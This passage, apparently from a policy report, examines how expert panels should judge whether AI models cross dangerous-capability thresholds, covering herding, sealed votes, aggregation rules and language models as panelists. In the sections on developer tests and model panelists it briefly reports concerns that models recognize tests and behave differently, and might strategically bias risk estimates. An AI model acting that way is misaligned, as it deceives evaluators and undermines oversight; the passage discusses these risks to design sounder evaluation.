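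Keeping members' names secret conflicts with publishing their declarations of interest, but a regulator can partly do both. It could publish a roster of 27 experts with all their declarations, then draw nine at random for each model and name them only after they have reported. An outside interest would need to win over five people to control a fixed, public panel of nine, but 14 of the 27 on the roster to expect a majority of those drawn. The EU's 60-member scientific panel is already large enough for such a draw. A random draw could select nine people from the same field, so the regulator should draw separately from each field, for instance three from biology, three from AI evaluation and three from security and forecasting.

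## Keeping judgments independent

Herding occurs when panel members move their stated judgments toward those of others and give less weight to their own information. If the first two speakers agree that a model is below the threshold, for example, the third may start to doubt their own worries and go along. Honest and careful people do this too, sometimes even when their reasoning is sound. As a result, a panel of excellent experts can lose most of what its members know in the first few minutes of a meeting.

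### How two early verdicts can settle the matter

Suppose nine panel members are deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone sees evidence. Each member privately examines different evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They then announce their verdicts one at a time, without describing their evidence.

1. The first member has nothing else to go on and announces what their own evidence indicates. Say this is "not crossed."
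2. The second member can infer what the first member's evidence was. If their own evidence agrees, they also say "not crossed." If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume they trust their own and say "crossed."
3. If the first two agreed, there is a 4 in 5 chance that they are right. A third member whose own evidence indicates "crossed" has one piece of evidence for that answer and two against it. The chance that the model has not crossed the threshold is still 2 in 3, so the rational choice is to say "not crossed."
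4. The fourth member knows that the third would have said "not crossed" whatever their evidence was, and so learns nothing from it. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two members disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third member starts afresh, so the cascade begins with the next pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9. In a long sequence some pair will eventually agree, and the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

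(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If all nine had written down their verdicts before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong only 14.5 percent of the time.

| Panel size | Majority wrong, independent votes | Majority wrong, speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 20.0% |

Speaking in turn does not reduce the accuracy of a panel of three, but it lowers the accuracy of a panel of nine by about six percentage points. A panel of 25 loses nearly all the benefit of its size.

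A cascade also makes the panel look much surer than it should. The nine members who speak in turn will be unanimous 56 percent of the time, and one in five of those unanimous verdicts will be wrong. Nine independent members will be unanimous less than 3 percent of the time, but only 1 in 513 of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong. A regulator who sees only a nine-to-nothing vote cannot tell whether the members judged independently.

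Real panel members differ in how much they know, and someone with decisive evidence can stop a cascade by speaking up. They also give reasons. If the first three had each described a test result instead of announcing a verdict, the fourth could have counted all the evidence.

### Reputation and rank

In a cascade, panel members are persuaded by other members' answers, so they believe what they say. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, distinguish this from herding to protect a reputation. Experts look incompetent if they are wrong alone but unlucky if everyone else is wrong too, so a biologist who privately thinks a model is dangerous may vote with a majority that thinks it is safe. An organizer can detect this second kind of herding by asking members again in confidence, because the biologist will change her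 answer and a member caught in a cascade will repeat the public one.

Sealed votes do less to prevent conformity if the panel later publishes them by name, because members can often guess what the majority will say and vote the same way. It helps to leave names off the votes, or to score members over many questions so that they earn some credit for being right when the majority is wrong.

Prizes for the best forecaster can instead push members toward extreme forecasts. This tends to make their own forecasts less accurate, but it can improve the average, which otherwise gives too much weight to what everybody already knows.

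Panel members can defer to rank even without a cascade or a fear of embarrassment. If a panel includes a famous virologist, other members may give the virologist's opinion more weight than it deserves and adopt the virologist's mistakes. The simplest precaution is to have everyone write down an estimate at the same time, then have the virologist speak last.

### Forecasters who could see each other's numbers

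The Blue Chip newsletter has surveyed about 50 professional economic forecasters every month since 1976. It publishes each forecast with the forecaster's name, along with the average, so forecasters can easily copy the average or a respected colleague. Ferderer and Freedman examined forecasts of US economic growth made 18 months before the end of the year being forecast.

| 18-month growth forecasts | 1977–1993 | 1994–2011 |
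|---|---|---|
| Variance among forecasters | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Typical miss of the average forecast | 1.13 points | 1.27 points |
| Typical miss of a naive forecast based on the previous year | 2.08 points | 1.51 points |
| Years when growth fell outside the whole range of forecasts | 2 of 17 | 9 of 18 |

Forecasters came to agree with each other much more, but their forecasts became no more accurate. The average forecast should have improved because growth became steadier, as the naive forecast's smaller errors show. Instead, the average forecast's advantage over the naive forecast shrank from 46 percent to 16 percent. Even the most optimistic forecast was too low every year from 1997 to 2000.

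The increase from 1.13 to 1.27 points is not statistically significant, and 35 years is a short record that includes a technology boom and a financial crisis. The pattern also appears only in long-range forecasts. At horizons of 14 months or less, more disagreement mostly went with larger errors, as one would expect if some years are harder to predict.

Nobody directly observed forecasters copying each other, either. The timing suggests they did, because the link between close agreement and large errors was strongest 23 months ahead, when forecasters could first see each other's numbers for that year. But Ferderer and Freedman also count the spread of similar models as herding. One prize-winning firm gave clients a version of its model to run on their own computers and encouraged them to start from its forecast or the Blue Chip average. Hiding the forecasts would stop people from copying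 numbers, but not from using the same model.

The newsletter may have contributed to the problem by advertising that its average forecast beat those of most members. Forecasters who believed this had a good reason to move toward the average, and each one who did made the average less useful to everyone else. An AI panel would create the same incentive if it published a running average before members had submitted their estimates.

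### What happened when Estimize hid the forecasts

Estimize is a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share, and it records whether each user looked at other people's forecasts first. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used these records to study 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015. Users who had looked were individually more accurate, but 59 percent of the time, the average forecast of those who had not looked was more accurate than the average of those who had.

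People who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from people who do not, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. These users could still see past earnings and the average forecast from Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within a day of it by a user who could see the full page.

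Hiding other forecasters' estimates made individual forecasts slightly less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. If hiding the estimates made no difference, a result at least this favorable would occur about 2 percent of the time.

Forecasts that are individually worse can have a better average. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share, and two users who can't see anyone else's forecast predict $0.90 and $1.10. Each misses by 10 cents, but their average is exactly right. If both had first seen someone else's forecast of $0.94 and moved halfway toward it, they would have predicted $0.92 and $1.02. Both would be closer to the truth, but their average would be $0.97 because both moved toward the same mistaken forecast.

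The benefit of hiding other users' forecasts was probably modest. In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made a blind forecast and could revise it as soon as they saw the others. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies and the revised average for two, with one tie. But most of the margins were fractions of a cent, and the revised average was almost 3 cents closer on Gilead. The errors for all 13 companies added up to $2.98 a share for both averages.

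In November 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone until they had made their own. Its average forecast was more accurate than the Wall Street average 57 percent of the time before the experiments and 64 percent of the time after the switch, for the same set of companies. The improvement was larger for companies with ten or fewer forecasts (55 to 64 percent) than for those with more than 30 (62 to 67 percent), which is encouraging for a panel of nine. But hiding other people's judgments helps only if members have some information of their own, and Estimize users, who include companies' employees and customers, may know things that AI reviewers working from one briefing do not.

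Da and Huang also found signs of deference. Users gave less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts from the site's most-viewed members. A user's past accuracy had no effect on their influence by this measure.

### Voting on new drugs

The work of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much closer to an AI panel's. The FDA asks these committees of outside experts about its most difficult applications, and members spend most of a day on the evidence before voting on whether a product is safe and effective. Until August 2007, members announced and explained their votes aloud, one after another. Since then, they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterward.

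*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares meetings before and after the change, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were unanimous | 45% | 26% |
| Share of spoken questions that named a committee member | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs that received their first boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

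A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety label, and if a drug needs one only after approval, the committee probably missed a risk. Greater strictness does not explain the committees' better record, since they recommended 72 percent of drugs after the change, up from 67 percent before it.

The drop in unanimous votes is what we would expect from the cascade example. But discussions also became broader after 2007, and in the statistical analysis, this accounts for slightly more than half of the drop. The suggested explanation is that members who expect to hear other people's votes can stay quiet during the discussion, whereas members who must vote without hearing them have to ask their questions beforehand. Speaking time also became more equal. If this explanation is right, the organizers of an AI panel should tell members at the start of the meeting that they will all vote at the same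 time, because much of the benefit comes during the discussion.

Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at the time. After adjusting for differences among the meetings, the drop in unanimity is smaller, from 45 to 32 percent. Newer drugs have also had less time for problems to appear. An analysis that accounts for this still finds fewer late boxed warnings, but there were only 11 withdrawals, so the change in withdrawals could be due to chance.

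In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord use the same change to estimate that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes indicated otherwise. The share of votes that were insincere was probably smaller, because a willing member switches only when the earlier votes go the other way. The estimate could be too high if broader discussion, as well as the hidden votes, made members disagree more after 2007.

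*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This seems to contradict the cascade account, in which late speakers join the majority. But the analysis excluded unanimous votes, where a complete cascade would appear. The pattern also held when members voted simultaneously, so speaking order seems to matter even when members can't see each other's votes. Since seats determined the order, an organizer can easily deal with this by drawing a new speaking order at random for each question.

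Simultaneous voting did not remove the reputational pressure on FDA committee members, who could still fear being the only dissenter. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe this system as still public because members say how they voted after the count.

### What to discuss and what to keep back

Deliberation can still improve a panel's judgments. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) also studied FDA committees and found that deliberation made the committees' decisions significantly more accurate. They used data from meeting transcripts to fit a model of how members learn from each other, so their result depends on the model's assumptions in a way that a randomized experiment's would not.

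Researchers have disagreed for years about whether seeing other people's answers helps or harms judgment. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* cites three papers for the view that others' answers can ground a person's own and make them more accurate, and three for the worry that they cause herding. The second group includes a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues. As Ferderer and Freedman describe it, people who saw others' answers to factual questions gave much less varied answers themselves, and their collective errors grew.

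The two sides are easier to reconcile if we separate evidence from judgments. When one panel member claims that a test was flawed, the others can check the claim, but an estimate such as "10 percent" mostly gives them a number to move toward. The drug committee study similarly recommends sharing information but holding back judgments until everyone has voted.

Groups, however, tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows rather than on what only some members know, partly because familiar facts make the speaker look competent and unfamiliar ones need explaining. An organizer can counter this by asking each member to write down before the meeting one relevant fact they think the others do not know, and by starting the discussion with those facts.

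Estimize collected forecasts before users had any contact with each other, while FDA panel members vote without seeing one another's votes after a day of discussion. A panel can do both by taking sealed estimates, discussing the evidence, and then taking sealed estimates again. This records what members thought on their own and still lets them use what they learn from the discussion.

### Separate estimates or one trusted staff

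In Kansas and Michigan, each member or agency must finish a forecast before the group discusses a joint one, according to CSG Midwest. Everyone therefore commits to a number before hearing what the others think.

These first estimates are not fully independent. An agency that expects to compromise can start lower than it believes, and because the same offices meet twice a year, each has a good idea of where the others will start. Agencies that use separate models can also make the same error, as when nearly every state underestimated revenue in 2021 and 2022.

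Krause and Douglas give nearly the opposite advice, which is to rely solely on information from an independent staff. They proposed this in the summary for AJPS but did not test it. The Kansas and Michigan cases can't show whether the advice is right either, because they rated one commission as too large and varied and the other as too small and uniform.

The better approach depends on how good the staff are and how different the members' mistakes would be. Suppose a panel is forecasting what percentage of novices will complete a laboratory task, and an expert staff's estimate typically misses by 3 percentage points. Five members working separately would each typically miss by 4. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their average misses by 3.1 points, so they might as well use the staff's estimate. If the correlation is 0.2, their average misses by only 2.4 points, so relying on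 the staff would lose useful information.

A single staff is the better choice when members have little information of their own, or when each faction would otherwise bring whatever numbers suit it. Separate estimates are better when members have different evidence or interpret it differently. Most panels need some of both, with the staff supplying definitions and facts and the members drawing their own conclusions. A briefing that ends with "the model is probably below the threshold" leads members to follow that conclusion, as they would follow a respected first speaker in a cascade.

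Evidence from the drug committees gives some support to Krause and Douglas's other suggestion, longer terms. The committees' discussions were broader when members had attended more meetings together, probably because people are more willing to say something unusual in front of colleagues they know.

### When everyone reads the same developer's tests

Sealed votes stop members from copying each other, but they don't help if all the members rely on the same evidence. In the cascade example, the majority of nine members was wrong 14.5 percent of the time when each had independent evidence. If all nine rely on a single test that is right two times in three, they will be wrong a third of the time. If they instead form three groups of three, each relying on a different, unrelated test of the same accuracy, the majority will be wrong 26 percent of the time.

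Most AI panels are closer to the single test, because their members all read the developer's measurements. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants worried about models that recognize a test and behave differently, developers who tune a model to the test, and unreported results. They also thought such tests were better at showing that a capability exists than how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

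Some participants proposed that developers produce the basic risk analysis and outside evaluators challenge it with independent information. They added that no organization should both provide services to a developer and audit it. The independence of the information is important for a panel because evaluators who only reanalyze the developer's data can find errors of arithmetic or interpretation, but will miss a capability that the original testers failed to draw out and that new tests might reveal.

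A panel can also measure how much its estimates depend on the developer's results. Before the first estimates, the organizer could randomly give half the members the developer's results and the other half an outside evaluator's, then have the halves exchange documents before the second round. If the two halves' first estimates are far apart, the estimates depend heavily on which results members read, and a panel given only one set could not have discovered this. Each member's first estimate will be less accurate because it is based on less evidence, but all members will have both sets for the second round.

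Independent evidence requires a second set of tests, which takes time and access that a developer may not provide. Without those tests, the panel should at least list the separate sources behind its finding. For example, a report that nine experts agree is much more useful if it adds that they all relied on one company's tests.

### Language models as panelists

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave a single model five roles, such as malware analyst, threat intelligence analyst and compliance officer. The model gave an estimate with reasons in each role. Another instance summarized the answers without attributing them, and the model then revised its estimate in each role.

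Lorenz and Fritz first tried questions with known answers. They removed one AI agent's score from a set of cybersecurity test results and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while the average of the other scores missed by 12 to 20. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty, because their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

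They then repeated studies that had used human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from models of varying ability, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of those human panels by only 5 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. In a second study, on ransomware, the models mostly agreed with people about probabilities but diverged on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers, where an independent check would be most useful.

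The five roles added very little variety. The table gives the average difference between estimates in the ransomware study.

| Comparison | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After one round of feedback, five "experts" running on the same model gave nearly the same answer. Human members also converged, but far less. An organizer who wants variety should use models from different developers and keep the first-round answers, which Lorenz and Fritz consider a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of final answers.

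These figures measure disagreement, not independence, because two models can give different numbers and still both be too low. Another result from the ransomware study comes closer to showing a shared error. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five roles on each model started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000. Two models from rival companies had misread an ambiguous question in the same way. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 percent of the human median.

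This is only one question, too few to calculate a correlation, but it shows that using models from several companies does not remove the risk of shared mistakes. That is unsurprising, given how much of their training material overlaps. The result also suggests that an organizer can safely run a draft question past several models before the human panelists see it, and read the models' reasoning for signs that the wording is unclear.

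Giving models a vote on dangerous capabilities is harder to defend. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to estimate the risks of systems of the same kind is circular, and that a capable model might bias its answers strategically. If a panel does include models, the model under review should have no vote, and all the roles running on any other model should share one. Without vote sharing, a panel of nine people that added five roles running on a single model would give five votes to what is roughly one new member.

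## Combining judgments into one finding

Suppose nine experts each estimate the chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Their answers are 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 40 and 60 percent, and the developer must apply extra safeguards if the panel's finding is 10 percent or more. Depending on the aggregation rule, these answers could require the safeguards, not require them, or produce no finding.

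### How revenue panels agree on a number

A state panel has to produce one number, even though each member may prefer a different one. State laws differ on how many members must accept the number and on what happens if they can't agree.

| State | Who decides | Agreement needed | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Four principals | All four | No official estimate exists |
| Michigan | Three principals | All three, within five days unless they agree to extend | The law's section on procedure names no fallback |
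| Louisiana | Four members | All four | The last forecast they all approved still applies |
| Connecticut | Two budget offices | Both | The state comptroller chooses a number within the range of their estimates |
| Nevada | Five members | A majority of those present | The majority outvotes the rest |

Florida's statutes, as published by the Florida House of Representatives, define consensus as the unanimous consent of all the principals, the officials who can vote. The Florida Senate's *Consensus estimating conferences; general provisions* (2020) lists them as staff of the governor, the Senate and the House, plus the head of the state's economic research office. Other participants can't vote, but they must prepare an alternative forecast if any principal asks for one. The Michigan Legislature's *The Management and Budget Act* (1984) also requires unanimity, and it rotates the chair among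 the principals each year.

A panel's rules for what happens after a failed vote matter a great deal. From November 2018, Louisiana House Speaker Taylor Barras or his stand-in repeatedly blocked a higher forecast that the state's nonpartisan economists recommended. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he gave way after five months and accepted the lower of two new estimates, which added $110 million for the current year and $119 million for the next. Barras said the extra months of data had made him more comfortable with the numbers, while the governor's administration called the delay political. He did not have to persuade anyone, because the old, lower forecast applied for as long as he refused.

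The panel deadlocked again in January 2020, this time by 3 to 1, with its independent economist and the two legislative leaders voting against the governor's budget chief (Associated Press, 2020). As a result, the governor's budget had to use the previous year's estimate, which was about $100 million less than economists expected, according to WWNO, a New Orleans radio station. In Florida, a principal can't keep the old estimate in force by blocking agreement, because once a conference is called, the state has no official estimate until the principals agree on a new one.

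In Connecticut, if the governor's budget office and the legislature's fiscal analysts can't agree on a revenue estimate, the comptroller must issue a number equal to one of their estimates or between the two, as the Connecticut Office of Policy and Management's *Consensus Revenue* explains. CT Mirror (2015) reported that the offices had never needed this fallback in the law's first six years. The fallback limits how much either office can gain by refusing to agree. But if the comptroller were likely to split the difference, each office would have a reason to start from a more extreme number. Requiring the comptroller to choose one of the two estimates would discourage that, since the more extreme estimate would be more likely to be rejected.

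Nevada avoids deadlock by voting. Its Economic Forum compares forecasts from budget staff of both branches, state agencies and a national forecasting firm, then debates and votes, according to The Nevada Independent. State law, as published on FindLaw, makes a majority of members a quorum and requires a majority of those present to agree. The Forum has five members, so three are enough to meet, and two of those three could in principle set the state's forecast.

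### Carrying these rules over to AI

A unanimity rule produces no finding in the nine-member example, because some members' estimates are above 10 percent and some are below. The outcome then depends on the fallback rule. If safeguards apply until the panel agrees they are unnecessary, one worried member can keep them in place. If the model counts as safe until the panel agrees otherwise, the member who said 2 percent can block safeguards. Copying Louisiana by keeping the last agreed finding would be a particularly bad choice for AI, because that finding would describe an earlier and probably less capable model.

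Unanimity also gets harder as a panel grows. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each member, judging independently, has a 90 percent chance of recognizing it. All members of a three-person panel will recognize it 73 percent of the time, but all members of a nine-person panel will do so only 39 percent of the time. A majority of the nine will recognize it 99.9 percent of the time. In practice, members' errors are correlated, which makes unanimity easier and a majority less reliable than in this example. Even so, a unanimity rule that works for three budget officials may be unworkable for nine biologists.

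The result of a majority vote depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether the chance is at least 10 percent, the panel votes no by five to four. If the question is whether the model has probably crossed the threshold, the panel votes no by eight to one, because only the member who said 60 percent votes yes. The second result would look far more reassuring to a regulator, even though the nine opinions are the same.

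The organizer also has to decide whether to hold one vote or several. According to the Guinn Center's *Nevada's May 2019 Economic Forum*, the forum votes on each major revenue source separately and on all the smaller ones together. Separate votes are convenient for taxes, which add up to a total, but they can go badly wrong when a finding requires several things to be true at once. In this example, a model crosses the threshold only if it helps with both planning and laboratory work.

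| Member | Helps with planning? | Helps with laboratory work? | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security analyst | Yes | No | No |
| AI evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each part, it concludes that the model crosses the threshold, although two of its three members think it does not. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it reaches the opposite result. The panel should choose between these procedures before it sees the evidence, because otherwise whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome by choosing the procedure.

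### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Averaging avoids deadlock because members don't have to agree. The mean of the nine answers is 16.4 percent, and the median, or middle answer, is 8 percent. The median is closely related to a majority vote. If members vote between two numbers at a time, and each picks the one nearer their own answer, the median wins against every other number.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The organizer converts all nine answers to odds, multiplies them together and takes the ninth root, which gives 0.113. Converting back to a probability gives

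0.113 ÷ (1 + 0.113) ≈ 10.1%.

| Rule | Finding | Do safeguards apply? | A single member's change that would reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.4% | Yes | From 60% to below 2% |
| Median | 8% | No | From 8% to 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.1% | Yes | From 5% to 4% |
| Majority vote on "at least 10%" | 5 to 4 against | No | From 8% to 10% |
| Unanimity | None | Depends on the fallback | None |

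The two highest answers account for 100 of the 148 percentage points summed to calculate the mean. Their influence improves the estimate if those members know something the others do not, but distorts it if they misread a test. The median would stay at 8 percent even if the highest answer rose from 60 to 99 percent. This protects it from extreme answers, but also means that a minority with good reason for alarm may not affect it. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging is a compromise, and gives 12.3 percent.

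Very low answers strongly influence the geometric mean of odds. If the member with the lowest answer said 0.1 percent instead of 2, the finding would fall from 10.1 to 7.5 percent, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. An answer of zero would force the finding to zero, however worried the other eight members were. A panel that uses this rule should therefore set minimum and maximum permitted answers.

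Unlike the other two, the mean is guaranteed a Brier score no worse than the average of the members' own scores. If the model in the example has crossed the threshold, the mean scores 0.70, the average member 0.73 and the median 0.85. If it has not, the mean scores 0.027 and the average member 0.063, but the median does better than both, at 0.006. In the long run, the mean would be a better forecast than the median only if models with this pattern of answers crossed the threshold more than about 12 percent of the time, and one finding isn't enough to tell whether they do.

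### When an average is too timid

All three averages can lose information. Suppose 10 percent of comparable models cross a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two panel members each have separate evidence that triples the odds, so each says 25 percent. All three averages are then 25 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would triple the odds twice, to 9 to 9, and say 50 percent.

Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremizing, or pushing an average closer to 0 or 100 percent. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studies an average closely related to the geometric mean of odds. It proves that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, extremizing this average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

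The usual version pushes the average away from 50 percent, which would lower the 25 percent average in the two-member example when it should rise. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues for pushing the average away from the base rate, which is how often the event normally happens. If it rains on 20 percent of days and the average forecast is 30 percent, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the adjusted forecast should be higher than 30 percent.

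The difference is important for rare events, but the method is hard for an AI panel to use because somebody has to supply a base rate and decide how far to adjust the average. Forecasters who answer similar questions repeatedly can estimate both from past outcomes, but nobody knows how often new models cross a novel weapons threshold. And if the two members who said 25 percent had read the same test report, their evidence would count only once and 25 percent would be right. Panels whose members all read the same developer's tests should not adjust their average.

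### Giving better forecasters more weight

Panels that average their members' judgments usually weight everyone equally. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that panels can instead weight members by measured performance. The best-known way to do this is Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke.

Each member first answers practice questions about quantities that the organizer already knows. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high number, which they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated member should find about one answer below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. A member's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated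 person would depart from this pattern at least as much through luck.

| Answers outside the member's range, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

These scores assume that the misses fall equally above and below the range. The organizer multiplies each calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a member could otherwise do well by making every range very wide. The product is the member's weight, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

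The weights can be very unequal. The member with eight misses on the practice questions has about a hundredth of the calibration score of the member with four, so two or three people may decide the result. In the nine-member example, if the members who said 40 and 60 percent fell below the cutoff and the rest had equal weights, the mean would drop from 16.4 to 6.9 percent and the safeguards would no longer apply.

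The practice questions determine whether that is an improvement. Cooke's method needs fewer of them than comparing forecasts of rare events does, because every range an expert gives for a quantity can be checked against the true value. But it rewards people for knowing the limits of their knowledge on questions with known answers, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. A new panel would do better to start with equal weights. It could later move to unequal weights for questions such as trial results, where it has a record to justify them.

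A prediction market is another way to give some people more influence. Participants buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent should be willing to pay up to 70 cents. Confident people can stake more, and the market price becomes the panel's finding. But Bolger and colleagues point out that participants are competing, so any comments they post are as likely to mislead as to inform. A market also needs an event to settle the contract, and there may never be one for a disputed capability threshold.

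### From Delphi to IDEA

The Delphi method tries to improve panelists' judgments before averaging them. Panelists answer anonymously, and a facilitator sends back a summary, such as the median and some of the reasons people gave. Panelists then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers have mostly stopped changing, and the facilitator combines the last set. The method suits groups too large to hold a useful meeting, such as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

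Anonymity makes it harder for rank to sway the panel, but members can still drift toward the median because it looks safe. Stable answers may mean that members have learned something or that they have given in. An experiment by Bolger and colleagues shows why changes of mind are a poor measure of success. People in the smallest and largest groups were the most likely to change their forecasts after seeing other people's, but group size had no effect on how much the forecasts improved.

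The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that lets the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then used it to estimate how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for that study agreed to take part.

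1. **Investigate.** Each expert worked alone, with background data on attacks made without AI. The questions took the form, "If this is the hardest task an AI model can do, how likely is an attacker with full access to it to complete this step?" For each, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those two, and their reasons.
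2. **Discuss.** The experts met online and compared their estimates and reasons. Superforecasters ran the discussion.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert worked alone again and gave a final set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combined the final estimates, counting all nine experts equally.

The protocol lets experts choose their own level of confidence because this seems to reduce overconfidence. Most people find it easier to name a plausible range and then say how sure they are of it than to name a range they are exactly 90 percent sure of.

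The experts don't have to agree at the end, so they have no number to bargain over. This procedure is close to taking sealed estimates before and after a discussion, except that the experts saw each other's numbers at the meeting. An organizer worried about herding could circulate only the experts' reasons.

The procedure takes a lot of work. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, even though the researchers left out any step that attackers already complete at least 85 percent of the time. The procedure took weeks or months and covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios.

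Some of the answers suggest that the experts were tired or confused. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, which implies that AI would make attackers much less effective. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. Murray and colleagues describe a check that could catch inattention when experts review numbers instead of producing them. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert and three errors, but any panel could easily use the same check.

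### Combining estimates that multiply

The cyber study calculates total risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. A panel could average each factor across experts and then multiply the averages, or it could multiply each expert's estimates and then average the totals. The two methods can give quite different results.

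Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks, each with a 50 percent chance. Their totals are 1 and 50 successful attacks, which average 25.5. Averaging each factor first gives 55 attacks with a 30 percent chance of success, a combination neither expert described, and a total of 16.5 successful attacks.

Murray and colleagues kept each expert's answers together. By computer, they picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, then repeated the process many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so the average of that spread is a version of the mean and is just as sensitive to the most worried members.

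The experts' combined estimate of total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, so reporting the median instead would have made the risk look much smaller. Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

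Lopsided ranges also make best guesses misleading. To turn an expert's range for a quantity into a full set of possibilities, the researchers fitted a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the curve for damage per attack runs from $100,000 to $1.8 million and peaks at $200,000, its mean is $450,000. An organizer who collected only best guesses would record $200,000 and miss more than half of the expected damage.

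Small differences between experts compound when their estimates are multiplied together. If one expert's estimate is 30 percent lower than another's on each of four factors, their total is 76 percent lower. The researchers repeated the exercise with five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were sometimes 70 percent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

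Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Weighting experts by this correlation would be a mistake, because it would penalize someone who disagrees with good reason and knows it.

No data exist to show whether the discussion improved these estimates or whether the final numbers are right. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates describe uncertainty about average damage, so they probably understate rare disasters, and they assume that attackers have full access to the AI with no safeguards. The method is still useful for finding the factor experts disagree on most, which a panel can then discuss or test.

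### Where to put the caution

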